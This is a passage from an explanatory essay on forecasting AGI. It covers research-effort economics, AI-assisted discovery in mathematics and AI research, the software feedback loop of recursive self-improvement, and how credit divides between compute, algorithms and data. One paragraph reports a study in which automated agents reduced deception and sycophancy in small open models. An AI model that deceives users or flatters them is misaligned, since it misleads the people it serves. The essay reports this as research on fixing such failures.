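Growth at that pace must eventually end if people supply the effort. If attendance rose by 21% a year from its 2018 level, it would reach 12 million in 2050 and pass eight billion, roughly the number of people alive today, in 2084. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the economy as a whole must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate. They call this a "Red Queen" prediction, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. But a forecast of AGI within 20 years requires effort to keep growing only until then.

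### Can better tools make up for harder problems?

Better methods, as well as more people, can offset rising difficulty. *New Species in the Old World* reports that zoologists now describe more new European animal species each year than a century ago, and over four times as many as two centuries ago, even though they have been cataloguing the continent's animals since 1758. Each new species makes the next harder to find, but methods for collecting specimens and telling them apart have improved faster. *Mammal virus diversity estimates are unstable due to accelerating discovery effort* finds that virus discovery also sped up in the 1960s, when laboratories gained new cell lines for growing viruses, and again in the 2000s with better genetic sequencing. Funding for the search grew in the 2000s too, so sequencing was not the only cause of the second increase.

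*The description and number of undiscovered mammal species* builds both influences into a formula:

species described in a period ∝ taxonomists × efficiency × species left to find.

Efficiency in this model can rise or stay level but never fall. The equation for insights can include rising efficiency by letting c, the number that converts effort into discoveries, grow at a rate h. The long-run slope then becomes (g + h) ÷ k. Suppose the 5% growth in the worked example comprises 3% from more people and 2% from better tools. If the number of people stops growing but the tools keep improving, the next 20 insights take 26 years and the next 40 take 63. Those waits are longer than on the straight line, but shorter than the 34 and 128 years needed if both stop.

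Tools have to keep changing for this to work. *Big and Small* (2010) describes the view of Derek de Solla Price, a founder of the quantitative study of science, that a field growing exponentially eventually reaches a ceiling, after which it may die out or reorganise around a new technology. Refining the old technology only leads to a plateau. The computer has been an unusually good tool for AI researchers. Arbesman says more generally in The Independent's *In their element* that exponential growth in processing power has made some once-hard problems easy, including the proof of certain theorems.

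A related reply is that a new paradigm supplies new easy problems. Steam power ran into diminishing returns, but then came electricity, the internal combustion engine and the semiconductor. Bloom and colleagues tested this by looking at the whole US economy, where any benefit from new product lines should show up. Research productivity had fallen there too, by the factor of 41 in the table. They concede that the search for entirely new products might be as productive as ever if the extra researchers had all gone into improving old ones, but they think this unlikely. That possibility is harder to dismiss for AI, because a boom built on one successful design can easily draw most newcomers into refining it.

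### Combining old ideas into new ones

In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman gave a reason to expect ideas to become more plentiful. New ideas often combine two old ones, and the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of ideas. Twenty ideas make 190 pairs, and 40 make 780. The Transformer is a fairly good example, since it combined attention with existing techniques for training deep networks.

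Recombination removes the fear that ideas will run out, but more pairs of ideas lead to more discoveries only if people try them, and most of the untried pairs may be worthless. In Weitzman's model, the possible combinations eventually exceed what people have the resources to develop, and growth then depends on how much effort they can put into testing.

Economists have also modelled research as a search in which most attempts fail. Samuel Kortum did so in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997). Each attempt draws a technique at random, and it counts as an advance only if it beats every earlier one. Suppose researchers have made D draws from an unchanging set of possibilities. The latest is equally likely to hold any rank among them, so its chance of being the best so far is 1 ÷ D. The expected number of records is

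1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/D ≈ ln(D) + 0.58.

A thousand draws produce about 7.5 records, and a million produce about 14.4. If the total number of draws grows by 5% a year, new records arrive at a steady rate, one every 20 years on average. Twenty such searches would together give one record a year, as in the worked example. Discovery gets harder here because a new method has to beat the best one already known, even without any special assumption about easy and hard problems.

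This result holds for any distribution of technique quality, as long as ties are impossible. The distribution determines how much each record improves on the last. If quality follows a Pareto distribution, a new record beats the old one by the same percentage on average, so a steady rate of records produces exponential progress. If very good techniques are rarer than that, the count of insights would still rise linearly, but each insight would on average improve AI capabilities by a smaller percentage than the one before.

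Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, combined the two approaches in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023). With n ingredients, a cook can make 2^n recipes by including or leaving out each one. Ten ingredients allow about a thousand recipes and 20 allow about a million. Jones showed that if the number of recipes people evaluate grows this fast, exponential progress continues even when excellent recipes are very rare. But each added ingredient doubles the number of recipes to test. The model therefore suits fields where testing takes very little time and effort, or where researchers can rule out most combinations without trying them.

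### What studies of software and AI have found

Erdil and colleagues tried to measure how research effort turns into better software. They define efficiency, A, by how little computation or data a program needs to reach a given level of performance, and they write I for research effort. Their equation, which comes from earlier work by Jones, is

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ.

If N is the natural logarithm of A, this is the equation for insights with β in place of k, θ in place of c and I^λ in place of S. The new exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the progress at any moment, and if λ is 0, extra effort adds nothing. The ratio λ ÷ β is called the "returns to research". With returns of 1.5, effort that grows by 10% a year eventually makes efficiency grow by 15% a year.

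| Field | Period | Returns to research | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess program | 2013–2024 | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

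The ranges are 90% intervals. Chess has by far the best data, with 255 usable measurements of Stockfish's strength and a daily record of how many tests its developers ran. Both exponents are clearly above zero, at 0.48 for β and 0.39 for λ, so improvements got harder to find and more testing helped. The data also include a large, sudden jump in 2020, when the developers added a neural network, a new tool from another field, to evaluate positions.

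The evidence for the two AI fields is much thinner. For each, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of improvement, such as a doubling of efficiency every nine months in computer vision. They combined it with a prior that allowed only positive values of β, so the analysis could not have found that ideas were getting easier to find. They also measured effort by counting authors, which left out the computing power used for experiments. If that computing power produced much of the improvement, the estimates attribute too much of it to the authors.

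Erdil and colleagues also reanalysed the data that Bloom and colleagues had used for the US economy. Productivity and the measured number of researchers rose together so closely that 66 yearly observations carried about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent ones. A statistical test couldn't rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the growth in research had no effect on productivity. They conclude that anyone who believes research drove the growth needs other reasons to believe it.

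A freeze in research effort delays arrival much less if λ is low. A growing field may make discoveries at a constant rate because they are getting harder or because researchers are duplicating one another's work. Discovery slows after a freeze if difficulty is the cause, but continues at the same rate if the added researchers were only duplicating work. With the chess program's λ of 0.39, 21% annual growth in effort is equivalent to only about 8% growth with a λ of 1. If a constant discovery rate implies a wait of 20 years, a freeze would extend it to 46 years with the chess program's λ, compared with 230 years with a λ of 1.

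The AI data leave the length of the delay very uncertain, as the estimates for computer vision show. At the measured pace, efficiency doubles five times in just under four years. If effort stayed constant, the next five doublings would take 32 years under the middle estimate of β (0.99), about six years at the low end of the 90% interval (0.22), and more than 300,000 years at the high end (4.05).

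## Could AI that does research speed discovery up?

Research effort might also jump. AI systems now write code, run experiments and prove theorems. If they can do the work of many extra researchers, a forecast that assumes a constant discovery rate puts arrival too late. The equation relating effort to difficulty, used earlier to estimate how much a freeze in effort would delay arrival, can also be used to estimate how much a jump would bring it forward.

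### A tenfold rise in effort

In the worked example, researchers find one insight a year, each insight makes the next 5% harder, and effort grows by 5% a year, which keeps the rate steady. Suppose AI multiplies effort by ten overnight, and effort then goes on growing by 5% a year. The wait for the next n insights becomes

(1 ÷ g) × ln[1 + (e^(kn) − 1) ÷ 10],

where g is the growth of effort and k is the rise in difficulty per insight, both 0.05 here. The next 20 insights take about 3 years instead of 20, and the next 40 take about 10 years instead of 40. Most of the benefit comes early.

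| Years after the jump | Insights found since | Insights found without the jump | Discovery rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 27 | 5 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 40 | 10 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 58 | 20 | 1.5 |
| 40 | 83 | 40 | 1.1 |

The boost fades because researchers who find insights ten times as fast also use up the easier problems ten times as fast. At ten insights a year, difficulty rises by 50% a year, so effort would have to grow by 50% a year to hold that rate. If effort grows by only 5% a year, the rate falls back towards one a year. At 5% a year, effort takes 46 years to grow tenfold, so the jump brings 46 years of growth forward, and the lead over the old path never exceeds 46 insights.

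The effect of a jump like this in 2026 on the Median Group's forecast depends on the Pareto shape the user chooses. With a shape of 1, the chance of AGI by 2050, given that nobody had built it by 2026, rises from 23% to 44%. With a shape of 0.23, which roughly reproduces the published forecast, it rises from 6% to 12%. Someone who thinks researchers have found only a few percent of what AGI needs won't expect AGI soon, even with ten times the effort.

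### What AI has discovered in mathematics

Mathematics gives the clearest evidence that AI can make discoveries, because a computer can check the result. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) describes the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step.

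In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The proof shows that a fluid pushed by a smooth outside force can reach infinite speed. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. That adds up to about 100 years of running time. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the thinking involved at the equivalent of about a thousand years. OpenAI's *Milestone* page also lists a result from May on the 80-year-old unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

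Bergal's older study, *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, shows how long such problems used to last. AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when they were posed and resolved, and updated the list in 2020. It then estimated the share still open at each age with a Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics that also uses data from unsolved problems by counting how long they have been open so far. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the results closely. On that curve, an open conjecture has a 0.6% chance of being resolved in any given year, however old it is.

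The Riemann hypothesis was 167 years old, which is not unusual, since the curve leaves 37% of conjectures open at that age. But the recent proofs came unusually close together. Six of the seven Millennium Prize problems were still open at the start of 2026, and two were solved within three months. If each had an independent 0.6% chance of being solved per year, the chance of two or more being solved in the same year was about 1 in 1,900. 80,000 Hours also reports that by September AI had solved six of 50 unsolved problems in a collection kept by Epoch AI. At 0.6% per year, about one of the 50 would be solved every three years, though not all of them are as famous as the ones in Bergal's sample.

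Bergal warns that the half-life may be distorted, because people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, and a conjecture may be famous because it was especially hard. But the half-life would have to be about 11 years, not 117, for two Millennium solutions in one year to have even a 1-in-20 chance. AI has made mathematicians much faster at settling stated conjectures.

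### Is proving a conjecture like having a new idea?

Bernhard Riemann had written down the question in 1859, and Lean could confirm the answer. A researcher looking for the next AI insight may have neither a clearly stated question nor a way to confirm the answer. Physics World similarly argues that, in mathematics, posing problems takes a broader range of skills than solving them.

The same article says that some proofs require new tools and structures, as Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem did. A proof that eluded everyone for 167 years presumably contains ideas nobody had stated, so these results shouldn't be treated as mere calculation. It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to AI. Alpöge, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".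 The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted its Navier–Stokes method after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people chose the method and the agents carried it out very quickly.

Some smaller cases are clearer. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that GPT 5.6 Pro solved two problems, each on the first attempt, that the mathematician Timothy Gowers had spent considerable time on. However, Gowers had chosen the problems.

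Many AI insights also began with a stated problem. LSTM and attention, for example, fixed known weaknesses in earlier networks. Continual learning is a stated problem today. An AI that is good at solving stated problems should therefore help with the ones researchers already know about, but it would help less if AGI also requires solving problems that nobody has noticed.

A proposed AI method is harder to check than a proof but easier to check than a theory of history. Researchers can train one model with the new method and one without it, using the same resources, and compare the results. But the test takes money and computing time, and a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one.

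### AI as an AI researcher

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues gave AI agents a research task of this checkable kind. The agents worked on ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each failure had a score, and the agents had to find ways to improve it. They reduced all ten failures, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This task is more like finding an insight than proving a conjecture is, because nobody had specified what form the answer should take. However, people had already identified the failures and decided how to measure them.

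Models do much worse when they have to judge ideas without testing them. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton showed models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the rerun doesn't show that models have got worse. Models were proving famous theorems during those months, but the rerun gives no sign that they got better at judging ideas.

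Poor judgment about which ideas to test raises the number of experiments needed per discovery. Suppose one proposal in 100 works. Without a judge to screen proposals, researchers run an average of 100 tests per success. A judge who classifies 60% of both good and bad proposals correctly cuts this to 67 tests, and one who classifies 77% correctly cuts it to 31. An AI that produces ideas easily but judges them with 60% accuracy would therefore need about twice as many experiments per insight as a human expert with 77% accuracy.

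In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found the same split between doing and judging. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. On METR's mostly software-based tasks, the horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, and the best public models have reached 27 hours. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3.

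METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers can train a model by trial and error more easily when a computer can mark the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, and notes that progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

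Everyday research also seems harder for AI than benchmark tasks of the same length. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided and fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared company data with extrapolations from METR's benchmark. The extrapolated time horizon, meaning the length of task AI can complete at an 80% success rate, was 33 times the actual horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times the actual horizon inside Google.

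### Has AI research actually sped up?

OpenAI estimates that its agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) cautions that research has many bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't keep pace with measures like the amount of code written. People at the company still decide which ideas to pursue.

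Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) adds that AI wrote most of the company's production code, while Google's internal index of capabilities rose at a steady pace. In November Koray Kavukcuoglu, by then head of Google DeepMind, seemed to contradict the report. In an interview described in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the quality and quick release of the Gemini 4 models.

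Both statements could be true. Three of the four models came out after Argon, and several releases in quick succession needn't mean faster underlying progress. The equation also predicts steady progress with a lot of AI help if problems are getting harder and AI adds just enough effort to compensate. Without that help, Google's index might have slowed down. Both sources have a stake in what they say, since a company benefits from reassuring readers in a safety report and from impressing them in a newspaper.

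The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic. METR, which had unusual access to the company, concluded that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times and notes that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

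Overall AI progress could also double without doubling the rate of discoveries on the Median Group's list. Many of the improvements that speed up an AI company's work are refinements far less significant than LSTM. A thousand of them could make a model much better without adding anything to the list.

### When experiments are scarce

The main argument against a large speed-up is that compute would replace ideas as the scarce input. Somebody still has to test each idea, usually by training a model, and the number of available chips limits how many tests anyone can run. Research effort includes equipment as well as labour, so ten times the labour isn't ten times the effort. How much the extra labour helps depends on how well it can substitute for compute.

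Economists often use a Cobb–Douglas formula for this. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally,

effort = √(labour × compute),

and ten times the labour gives only 3.2 times the effort. Labour would have to rise a hundredfold to give ten times the effort.

A more pessimistic assumption is that labour and experiments alternate. If a project spends half its time on labour and half waiting for experiments, making the labour ten times as fast cuts the total time to 55%. Projects then finish 1.8 times as fast, and even infinitely fast labour would only double the pace. 80,000 Hours applies this reasoning to programmers, who spend much of their time working out what to build. In the most pessimistic case, compute alone determines the pace, and extra labour doesn't increase it.

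| Effect of ten times the labour | Multiple of research effort | Next 20 insights | Next 40 insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only labour matters | 10 | 3 years | 10 years |
| Labour and compute matter equally | 3.2 | 9 years | 22 years |
| Labour and experiments take turns | 1.8 | 13 years | 30 years |
| Only compute matters | 1 | 20 years | 40 years |

The table uses the numbers from the worked example and assumes that labour and compute both keep growing by 5% a year after the jump. AIs that do research need chips to run on, which leaves fewer for experiments. Udinmwen reports that some researchers' coding agents use up to $23,000 of computing a day.

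Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses METR's finding at Anthropic to estimate how much AI must be helping. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the 2020 forecast based on training compute, now works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Capabilities grow through better software and more training compute. If software normally supplies half of that growth and compute growth hasn't changed, software must improve three times as fast for capabilities to grow twice as fast. Cotra settles on a software speedup of two to three times. Under a Cobb–Douglas formula, labour must rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times.

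Even that isn't enough, because the boost fades unless AI's contribution keeps growing. Cotra estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that the uplift to labour would need to be about tenfold after several months of faster progress. Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about twelvefold. The agreement is encouraging but weak, because people judge their own productivity poorly and Cotra's figure depends on the assumed formula.

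### The software feedback loop

AI's contribution could keep growing without more chips if each improvement makes AI a better researcher. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this software feedback loop into three stages. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. The loop speeds up only if its gains outweigh the rising difficulty of finding the next improvement.

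In the equation that Erdil and colleagues fitted to software, the growth rate of efficiency, A, is proportional to A^(−β) × effort^λ. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If effort rises in proportion, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress then accelerates if λ is larger than β, which means the returns to research, λ ÷ β, exceed 1. The middle estimates of these returns are above 1 for computer vision and reinforcement learning, though both ranges extend below 1. The middle estimate for the chess program Stockfish is below 1.

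If compute for experiments is fixed, the loop needs higher returns to research to speed up. If compute matters as much as labour, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies effort by only √2, and the returns must exceed 2. None of those middle estimates is that high. For example, if λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, the returns are 1.4. If only labour matters and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, the next two take 10.4 and 9.1 months. If compute matters equally, they take 13.3 and 14.8 months, and the loop gradually slows down.

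But the condition is easier to meet if better software makes each AI researcher more capable as well as cheaper to run. If doubling efficiency quadruples useful labour, the threshold falls from 2 back to 1. Davidson thinks the Anthropic evidence supports a strong effect, because a moderate rise in measured capability produced a large rise in research labour.

Anthropic's experience also counts against the strongest versions of the compute argument. Labour accelerated there while compute growth didn't, and progress still roughly doubled, which couldn't have happened if compute alone set the pace. Davidson considers a later bottleneck more plausible, and the experience so far can't rule it out. If labour and experiments alternate, for instance, research speeds up noticeably at first but never reaches twice its old pace.

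Cotra notes that extrapolating a compounding acceleration would bring superintelligence within a year. Davidson is less confident, and thinks the loop could either accelerate or peter out once AI does all AI research. Even if it peters out, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast. One reason for doubt is that some algorithms may work only in very large training runs. Without more chips, researchers couldn't discover or use those algorithms, even with help from many AI systems.

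## Does AI progress depend on insights or on computing power?

The Median Group left compute out of its model because it expected a shortage of ideas to limit progress before a shortage of compute did. Many researchers doubt that ideas are the scarcer input, and if some algorithms work only in very large training runs, new ideas can't do much without the compute to use them. The model also counted every insight above a minimum standard equally, whether it made AI slightly better or a hundred times better. Experiments on language models suggest that one or two insights have contributed more than all the others combined.

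### Why the remaining number could be zero

The best-known case for compute is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. It concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use computation have beaten the alternatives by a large margin. Most researchers work as if the computing power available to them will stay the same, so they improve a program by building in human knowledge. But computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, and in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more of it becomes available for general methods to use.

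The blogger Gwern drew a stronger conclusion from GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020. GPT-3 was more than ten times as large as any earlier neural network. Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* notes that many people expected diminishing returns from such a large increase, but they didn't appear. The strong form of the hypothesis is that once researchers have a design that scales, more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as they train larger networks, without a clever new design.

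Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, distinguish the strong scaling hypothesis from a weaker, experimentally testable claim that a model's error rate falls as a power law of compute. They argue that the strong hypothesis is unfalsifiable because it doesn't predict which abilities will emerge or when.

Some error is unavoidable in predicting text, since writers are not fully predictable. The rest is the reducible error, and the power law for it is

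reducible error = constant × compute^(−0.093).

The exponent comes from small Transformers trained at a range of sizes in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). With this exponent, halving the reducible error takes about 1,700 times as much compute. The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, companies could halve the error in a little over five years without any new insights.

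If AGI is just a larger version of a system that already exists, no insights remain to be discovered, so the insight-based formula gives a wait of zero. The actual wait then depends on compute. For example, if AGI needs 1,000 times as much training compute as today's largest run, and training compute keeps growing 4.1-fold a year, the wait is about five years. But nobody knows whether the right multiple is 1,000 or a billion, because nobody knows how well an AGI would have to predict text.

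### Ideas that waited for computers, and ideas that made scaling possible

Defenders of insight counting can reply that researchers had to discover the methods before anyone could scale them. *AI Generations* (2025) describes algorithms as the limiting factor from the 1950s to the 2010s, and points out that the deep learning era depended on decades of earlier work on algorithms. Backpropagation and the ReLU rule, for example, had their greatest effect decades after researchers first described them, once computers were much faster.

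This makes the dates on a list of insights a poor guide to when AI improves. The list can grow steadily for decades while systems hardly get better, and systems can then improve quickly using ideas that have been on the list for 30 years. Some recent insights may also need more compute than anyone has yet.

Researchers can compare the effects of better ideas and better hardware by running old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider did this with programs that solve logical formulas. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2019 programs on 1999-era computers solved about as many problems as early-2000s programs on 2019 computers, so 20 years of ideas had helped about as much as 20 years of hardware. In 2013, Katja Grace found that gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware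 in fields including chess, Go and physics simulation. According to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Grace considered these figures optimistic, partly because people pay more attention to problems on which progress is fast.

A smaller example comes from neural networks. Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network for reading handwritten digits, keeping the network's original size but using modern training techniques. The error rate fell by 60%.

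Making networks larger also required new ideas. In a very large network, the error signals used in training can explode or vanish, and the chips can run out of memory. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, argue that much research on model design has consisted of removing such limits. Examples include the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each piece of text, and FlashAttention, which speeds up attention by moving less data in and out of memory. If they are right, many insights contributed mainly by letting companies use more compute, and a forecaster can't cleanly separate the effect of insights from the effect of compute.

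### Dividing the credit between compute and algorithms

Ho and colleagues tried to separate them statistically. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 for which they knew the size, the amount of training text, the publication date and the error in predicting standard passages. Their preferred model starts from the formula

error = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β,

where N is the number of adjustable connections in the network, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. To include better methods, they multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the publication date. A network from 2020 then has the error that a larger network with more text would have had in 2014. Fitting the formula to the data gives the rate at which those factors grow.

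The compute needed to reach a given error halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. If that trend held from 2014 to 2023, better methods had the same effect as using about 22,000 times as much compute. Actual compute grew about a million-fold over the same period. Because the two gains multiply, it is natural to divide the credit on a logarithmic scale, which gives compute about 58%.

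Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values, which divide credit between overlapping contributions. Suppose more compute alone would cut a model's error by six points, better methods alone by four, and the two together by eight. Compute cuts the error by six points if it is added first and four if it is added second, so it gets credit for the average, five. Better methods get credit for three. The calculation gives these shares for pairs of real models.

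| Change | Larger networks and more text | Better methods |
|---|---|---|
| Basic recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| LSTM (2016) to Transformer (2018) | 79% | 21% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 95% | 5% |
| Basic recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |

Overall, they attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement to compute and 5% to 40% to algorithms. Insights could still contribute substantially, but these estimates are evidence against treating them as the only input.

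These estimates have serious weaknesses. Models with the most compute may also use the best methods, which makes it hard to separate the two effects. Gundlach and colleagues report an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this could shrink the estimated progress in algorithms about tenfold. Agreement with other estimates adds little support. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, by Steven Byrnes, compares three estimates that put the halving time at six to eight months. Two concern the cost of training a model and the third the cost of running one. Byrnes argues that even the first two are misleading, for different reasons.

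### A few changes whose value grows with compute

To test individual ideas, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern Transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same error. Most of the newer components cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the move from the LSTM to the Transformer, cut it by a factor of 7.9. Even with generous allowances for improvements they didn't test, the total stayed below 100, far short of 22,000.

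They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes and found that the Transformers' error fell faster as compute grew. As a simplified example, suppose an old design and a new one perform equally well with a small amount of compute, but each tenfold increase in compute cuts the old design's reducible error by 11% and the new design's by 21%. The old design then needs 100 times as much compute to match what the new one achieves with 10 times as much.

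| Compute for the old design | Compute for the new design | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none |
| 100 | 10 | 10-fold |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100-fold |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000-fold |

A researcher who compared the two methods using the smallest amount of compute would see no reason to switch. With a million times as much compute, the same insight gives a 1,000-fold advantage, even without any further discoveries.

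In experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the Transformer to reach one level of error and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to 2023 computing budgets and estimated a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold over the LSTM.

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to an early Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
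| Better balance between network size and amount of text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The second row refers to advice on how to use a growing compute budget. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of it into larger networks. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that network size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, and demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla. Following the older advice wastes little compute at the scales Kaplan's team tested, but more and more as budgets grow.

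Two changes therefore account for 88% of the estimated gain. Ho and colleagues had estimated that the Transformer gave only a 7.2-fold gain, or about 20% of the progress from algorithms. Their statistical model treated its advantage as nearly the same at every level of computing power, so they attributed to the passage of time much of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the Transformer.

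The measured speed of progress also depends on which old system a forecaster compares with new ones. In a hypothetical example, a company trains one mixture-of-experts Transformer a year, each with more compute than the last and no other change. Its algorithms seem to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer, because they are always twice as efficient as the ordinary Transformer.

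These results depend on a very long extrapolation. The largest networks in the scaling experiments had 29 million connections, and the 2023 budgets were more than a thousand times larger than any in the experiments. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* discusses an earlier version of the results and calls the dependence on scale plausible, but warns against relying too much on one paper. Better-tuned LSTMs might also do better with large budgets than the trend implies. Even if the 3,360 figure is correct, it is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 it is supposed to explain.

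If the results are roughly right, the discovery rate also depends on compute. An insight that helps only in large training runs can look unimpressive in a small test, so researchers with small budgets may discard it. If compute stopped growing, researchers would be slower to discover such insights and to use them.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version of this dependence. Economists usually model an AI system's capability as the quality of its algorithms multiplied by its training compute, so doubling either one doubles the result. In the extreme model, better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to use them. A sudden leap in algorithms, perhaps from automated research, would not have its full effect until more chips were available.

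### How much came from better text?

Besides compute and insights, AI progress depends on training text, which companies have greatly improved. Patel and Han chose a published model design and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models using combinations of the two and graded them on ten fairly easy tests. At the largest compute budget, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, while switching from the 2019 design to the 2025 design reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

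The 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 collection drew on a much larger part of the web and used a program trained to predict which pages would improve a model. Training such a filter might count as one insight, but much of the work on data is patient collection and cleaning. A list of insights also omits the billions of dollars that, according to Epoch AI, leading companies spend on data.

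Better training text may also improve test scores more than general ability. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), by Beren Millidge, compares Llama 2, which was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, with the newer Qwen3. Qwen3's developers trained it on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions designed to raise its benchmark scores. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would still answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 more accurately, but no benchmark tests this.

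The balance may be different for the largest models. Patel and Han think small networks need carefully chosen text because they have little room to store it, while large ones can train on a lot of low-quality text without much harm. Patel and Han's experiments also couldn't show how much design improvements contribute in huge training runs, where Gundlach and colleagues would expect such improvements to matter most.

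### One large step or many small ones?

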